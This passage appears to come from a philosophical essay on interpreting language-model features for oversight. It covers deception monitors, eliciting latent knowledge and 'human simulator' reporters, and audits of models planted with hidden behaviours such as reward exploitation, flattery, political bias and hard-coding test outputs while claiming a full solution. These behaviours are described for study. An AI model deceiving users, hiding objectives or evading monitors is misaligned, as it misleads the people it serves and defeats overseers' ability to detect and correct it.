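If the feature accurately tracks one of these conditions, the overseer can trust the monitor about the instructed lie and the correct balance without knowing which condition it is. Those two answers resemble the training examples, but the overseer can't rely on the monitor for the other two. An alarm about the flat-earther may only waste somebody's time. Failing to flag the emptied account is worse, and we should expect that failure on two of the three candidates.

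Field designed his rule for cases where there is no fact to discover, but the team in this example may not have looked for one. It could run the model on the last two cases. If the feature is active only for the flat-earther, it tracks statements the model represents as false. If it is active only for the emptied account, it tracks attempts to mislead. If it is inactive for both, it tracks instructions to lie. If it is active for both, none of the three candidates is right and the team's list is incomplete.

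The overseer therefore doesn't need to choose between the two diagnoses to know which verdicts to trust. A verdict that holds on every candidate is safe whether the team doesn't know which candidate is right or no single one is. But the two diagnoses have different remedies. If the team is ignorant, it needs another test. If the tests are complete and the feature responds to most attempts to mislead, some role-play and a few jokes, more testing won't make "deception" fit exactly, so the team needs a more precise label or a different monitor. Papineau (1996) similarly argues that scientific terms have imprecise definitions but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate, and that a term needs a refined definition only in the special cases where it does.

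All this depends on having the right list of candidates. If every training prompt was short, "has been told to lie in a short prompt" is also a candidate. The monitor's verdict on the instructed lie is then no longer safe if the lie comes at the end of a very long conversation, because the new candidate doesn't apply there. Field warns of the same problem in physics, where future theories may draw distinctions that we miss, so our terms may be indeterminate in ways we can't yet recognise.

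### Features without a human concept

The right candidate may also be something we have no word for. Some interpretability research seems to rely on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*, the idea that everything a network computes consists of operations on features, each of which is a direction with a single meaning that people can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and overseers could check it for dangerous entries. Perhaps few researchers hold the hypothesis in this form. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but it doesn't follow that they represent everything that way, or that every direction has a meaning we would recognise.

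A computer program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count. The count affects the result, but it needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network contained a feature like this count, someone who tried to name it from the texts that activate it might find no pattern, or a misleading one. We could understand the feature only by working out how the rest of the network uses it.

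Human concepts don't come in obvious units either. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a combination of many breeds, and a network might divide animals differently. If it also divides conversations differently from us, "deception" may be the nearest English word for a feature without being exactly right. Partial reference still lets us say that many of the feature's alarms are correct, just as people said true things with "heavier than" before Newton.

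A network may also do something without having a feature for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent things *tacitly*, through what it is disposed to do, without storing them as separate items. A chess program may rank one move above another because it has searched thousands of continuations, even if no component represents why the move is better. Many animals behave as if trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing in them represents that goal.

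A model might mislead people in the same way, through many small habits such as leaving out an awkward figure or answering a narrower question than the user asked. If these habits worked together to keep users misinformed, the model could count as deceiving them under the working definition, which requires only that it organise its behaviour towards that result. But it might have no feature that "deception" would describe even roughly, and an overseer who checked every feature in a catalogue might find nothing alarming.

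## What does an overseer need to know about a feature?

A list of features can miss deception that has no feature of its own, so overseers must also watch what a model does. The second premise of the harmlessness argument is that oversight depends only on what the model does and would do, and on the effects of interventions. Whether this is true depends on what people use labels for. The bank that runs the model might use a label to raise an alarm, predict what the model will do in a new setting, choose a way of changing it, or justify a decision to somebody else.

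### Raising an alarm

Suppose the bank's model has 10,000 conversations a day and misleads the customer in ten of them. A monitor that reads one feature catches nine of the ten, but it also flags 0.1% of the honest conversations, which is about ten. About half of its alarms are correct. If the model misled only one customer a day, about one in twelve of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

To decide whether each alarm deserves an hour of someone's time, the bank needs to know how often the model misleads people, how often the feature is active when the model misleads them, and how often it is active otherwise. A proxy function changes none of these numbers. The bank also doesn't need to know what the feature does inside the network.

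Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for when a pattern of activity *represents* a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent its input. For example, researchers could copy activity from a conversation in which a user is lying into one in which the user is honest, and check whether the model treats the honest user as a liar. An alarm requires only that the activity carry the information. But even the full standard concerns only what the activity correlates with and what it causes, so a deflationist could accept it.

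All three of the bank's numbers depend on someone finding out whether customers were misled. The bank can check this against the customers' balances, but other overseers may have no such record.

### Forecasting conduct in a new setting

The bank may not be able to predict from a feature's record with account holders what will happen when the model starts advising people on mortgages. The second premise covers what the model *would* do, including in mortgage conversations, but the bank has not seen those conversations and must infer what they will be like.

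One way to predict what a network will do is to study how it reaches its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. Suppose one program adds by carrying digits and another looks up answers in a table that covers only numbers below 57. They give the same answers for numbers in the table, but anyone who reads the code can predict that the lookup program will fail on 68 + 57, without settling what the numerals refer to. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a particular distribution of inputs. An explanation could match every step on familiar prompts and still give a wrong prediction if the network used a different procedure for unfamiliar ones.

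The bank could also ask the model what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many responses and uses it to predict other responses. For the best models, a single question asking for a probability recovers over 90% of this predictive performance. Weaker models' stated probabilities predict their behavior much less well.

A model might also have information that it doesn't report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes how to check for this by asking a model for a probability and then, in a separate conversation, asking it to act on the same case. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the case, the model's action shouldn't help anyone predict the truth better. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred accounts a 50% chance of being fraudulent, but then freezes almost exactly the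 fraudulent ones. It evidently had information that it didn't report. But this test works only if someone can find out which accounts were fraudulent.

### When nobody can check the answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out, and the system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake, and nobody can tell this from the video. To predict the misleading video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The developers therefore train a *reporter*, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal activity and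 answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

Overseers can train the reporter only on scenes in which people are sure of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of these right. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. For instance, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree only when a plan fools people, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

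The label "what the model knows" is therefore underdetermined, since only one of the two reporters would warn of a theft. A team unsure whether its feature tracks lies or instructions to lie can find out by testing a new case. The vault's developers can also test a new case, but if the reporter answers "yes", they don't know whether to mark that answer wrong.

Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would favour the direct translator, and find a counterexample to each proposal. They first suggest that a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the result truthfully. But a reporter could fit these labels by simulating a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more about how the vault works, but training may give the predictor knowledge that people could not acquire with comparable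 resources, even with help. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model might have no component corresponding to diamonds, so they could not use it to answer the question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology mismatch*.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the worry into a theorem. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one that the system itself considers most probable. For a question about a quantity Y, the answer y is honest when

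Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every alternative y′, where Pr stands for the system's own probabilities. If a system thinks a program is 70% likely to contain a bug, "It has a bug" is the honest answer even if the program turns out to be fine.

Suppose an engineer grades a system's judgements of whether programs are correct, but always misses one kind of bug, which occurs in 2% of programs. A system that reports every bug scores 98%, and one that predicts the engineer's opinion scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that if graders make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system with the best possible score will imitate the graders. Even if the grading is flawless during training, if the graders would make mistakes on other inputs, a training method that doesn't favour one equally capable system over another may produce either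 an honest system or an imitator.

The theorem doesn't show how likely the imitator is. It also covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so a method that looks at how a system computes its answers might do better. The second premise still holds, because the two reporters differ in what they would say and in how they compute it. But the premise concerns everything a model would do, while overseers can grade only part of this, and the vault example shows how much may depend on the rest.

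Researchers have since tried several ways to avoid relying on human grades. Contrast-consistent search, from 2022, was an early attempt, but in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests it mostly learned to detect negation. Others have built benchmarks for testing proposed solutions, or trained one model to describe another's activity in words. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on oversight standards ranging from weak to strong, then asking it in deployment for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. This is meant to teach the model how answers change as evaluators improve. But an ideal evaluator never grades the model's answers, so the model could still learn to imitate an unusually careful human.

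### Auditing for a planted secret

Researchers who plant a secret in a model can check whether anyone finds it. In a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model without knowing that it had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, and three of them discovered this objective. People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator.

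The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two kinds of further training to discourage the models from confessing, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

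The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using chat alone. The best additional tool, which did not use the model's internal activity, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied passages of plain text, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format.

Another tool gave the investigator the labels of features from a sparse dictionary. It ran the model on 50 general prompts, collected the most active features at each token, and discarded tokens where those features had no common theme. The tool provided little benefit overall, but it helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 with the tool. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until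 the bias became clear. With each of three other tools, the investigator succeeded on this model in 14 or 15 runs.

A relevant label didn't always help. Given impossible programming problems, one model wrote code that returned the expected test results and presented it as a complete solution. The dictionary produced a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

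In these audits, investigators used labels as leads. The label "AI governance" doesn't describe a bias against regulation, and the investigator established the bias from the model's answers. A label with the wrong extension can still be a useful lead if it suggests a good question. An alarm's label has to meet a higher standard, because people may act on it without asking the model anything.

Features sometimes reveal a secret more directly. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse. The researchers looked for features that were much more active in transcripts where a model pursued its objective than in ordinary ones, and the texts that most activated these features named the dessert. But the model was already recommending the dessert in those transcripts,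 so a person could also have noticed the objective by reading them.

Both projects used narrow additional training to plant their secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that secrets planted this way may leave clearer traces than a harmful tendency that develops gradually, so a real hidden objective could be harder to find.

### Choosing an intervention

An overseer who wants to remove a harmful tendency by changing the model's internal activity needs to know what the change will do. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator an "honesty" direction, computed from the difference between the model's activity on honest and dishonest responses. Adding this direction often made models produce confessions to misbehaviour they had not been trained to show. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. "Honesty" was therefore a poor description of the direction's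 effect, even though it described the examples used to compute the direction.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to explain what different tests can establish. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Test | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
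|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Does the activity differ when the model refuses? | Someone can predict refusal from this activity | Whether the activity has any effect on refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal in the conditions tested | Whether other components also cause refusal, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of request |
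| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this request? | The change would have caused refusal on this occasion | Whether it would do so for other requests |

Observing that a feature is active when a model refuses can mislead, because an earlier layer might cause both the activity and the refusal. Changing the feature's activity would then have no effect on refusals. An intervention rules this out, but its result is usually an average. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests before the intervention and 80 after it. The intervention may have produced 20 new refusals, or it may have produced 30 and also made the model comply with 10 requests it used to refuse. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's responses to each request with and without the intervention.

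This is easier with a neural network than with a medical patient because experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. Researchers still have to decide what else to hold fixed, such as the words the model has already written.

Even a complete set of such comparisons covers only the requests that were tested. Suppose that a model has two features, r and s, and refuses whenever either is active, but s is inactive on every request in the test set. Switching r off then always prevents refusal and switching it on always causes it, so the researchers conclude that r controls refusal. If s responds to harmful requests written in verse, the model will still refuse those when r is off. The researchers missed this because they set r themselves but let the test requests determine the state of everything else in the network, including s. For the same reason, turning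 down a "deception" feature could stop every lie in a test and leave another mechanism for deception intact.

Joshi and colleagues note that how much an overseer needs to know about a representation depends on the task. To sort inputs into two classes, the overseer only needs to know the representation up to an invertible linear change and a shift. Steering a model towards a concept may require finding the group of dimensions that carries it, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating individual components. A linear change that mixes components might therefore not harm a refitted probe but ruin an edit. None of these tasks requires choosing between a standard reading and a proxy reading.

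Some interpretability researchers, including Neel Nanda, recommend worrying less about what a model's components really are and judging methods by how well they do on carefully chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail in deployment. They accept that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, and argue that causal assumptions help people identify which input changes are likely to make a method fail.

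### Justifying a decision to others

Suppose the bank switches the model off and has to explain why to a regulator. "The model was deceiving customers" gives the regulator a reason, because people already have laws and moral views about deception, whereas "Direction *w* exceeded its threshold" may be true but doesn't give one. The bank therefore needs a word that other people understand, and someone might think that the feature's reference finally matters here.

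A deflationist can answer that the bank needs evidence that the model deceived customers. Transcripts, account records, the feature's activity and the results of interventions can all provide this evidence. Once the bank has described these, there is no further question about what *w* really stands for. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach in practice. It treats features as intermediate steps that "derive their meaning from the causal chains in which they participate", and studies grammatical number by measuring how likely the model is to produce a singular or a plural verb.

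This answer is less satisfying for people who receive a warning without the evidence behind it. Suppose a company sells the bank a "deception" monitor whose feature tracks only statements that the model represents as false. The bank's manager thinks that deception includes misleading people with true statements. When the monitor gives no warning, the manager concludes that nobody is misleading the customers, although the model may be misleading them by saying, truthfully, that their accounts were full this morning. The company could have sent the manager a long account of what activates the feature and what it affects, but a one-word label can replace that account only if the company and the manager understand the word in the same way.

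Researchers have this problem among themselves. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Verbs such as "encodes" were often responsible, because some readers take them to mean only that a probe can extract the information, while others take them to mean that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's immature terminology, not to unreliable findings.

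The deflationist can accept that people must share a word's meaning, and say that they share it when they apply the word to the same cases and draw the same conclusions from it. The company and the manager could reach this agreement by discussing a few examples, and a complete proxy reading would never prevent them from doing so. On this view, a warning requires people to coordinate their use of a word, but the word doesn't need a unique referent.

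That seems right about the manager, but people who agree on examples may still disagree about the next case. A model might send a customer ten separate messages, each true and fair by itself, that together leave her with a false belief. If the company and the manager have never considered whether this is deception, they have to decide, as people who write laws and contracts often do.

The best label may also vary with the audience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation depends on the concepts its recipient has and what they want to do. An engineer who plans to edit the model may need a precise description of a feature, while "misleading statements about balances" may be more useful to the regulator.

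Sharing a language with the model itself could be much harder. Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers unambiguously to something that both the developers and the system have in their models of the world. They acknowledge that if the system's model contains nothing that corresponds to the question, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. If a predictor had nothing corresponding to "diamond", people might find several translations that agreed about every ordinary diamond but disagreed about an unusual one.

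Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and consider clear ones, such as a thief swapping the diamond for a fake. They accept that a model understands a question if, for example, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms. A human simulator is built to make such predictions, so by this test it could understand "Is the diamond still in the vault?" as well as anyone does and still answer "yes" after the theft.
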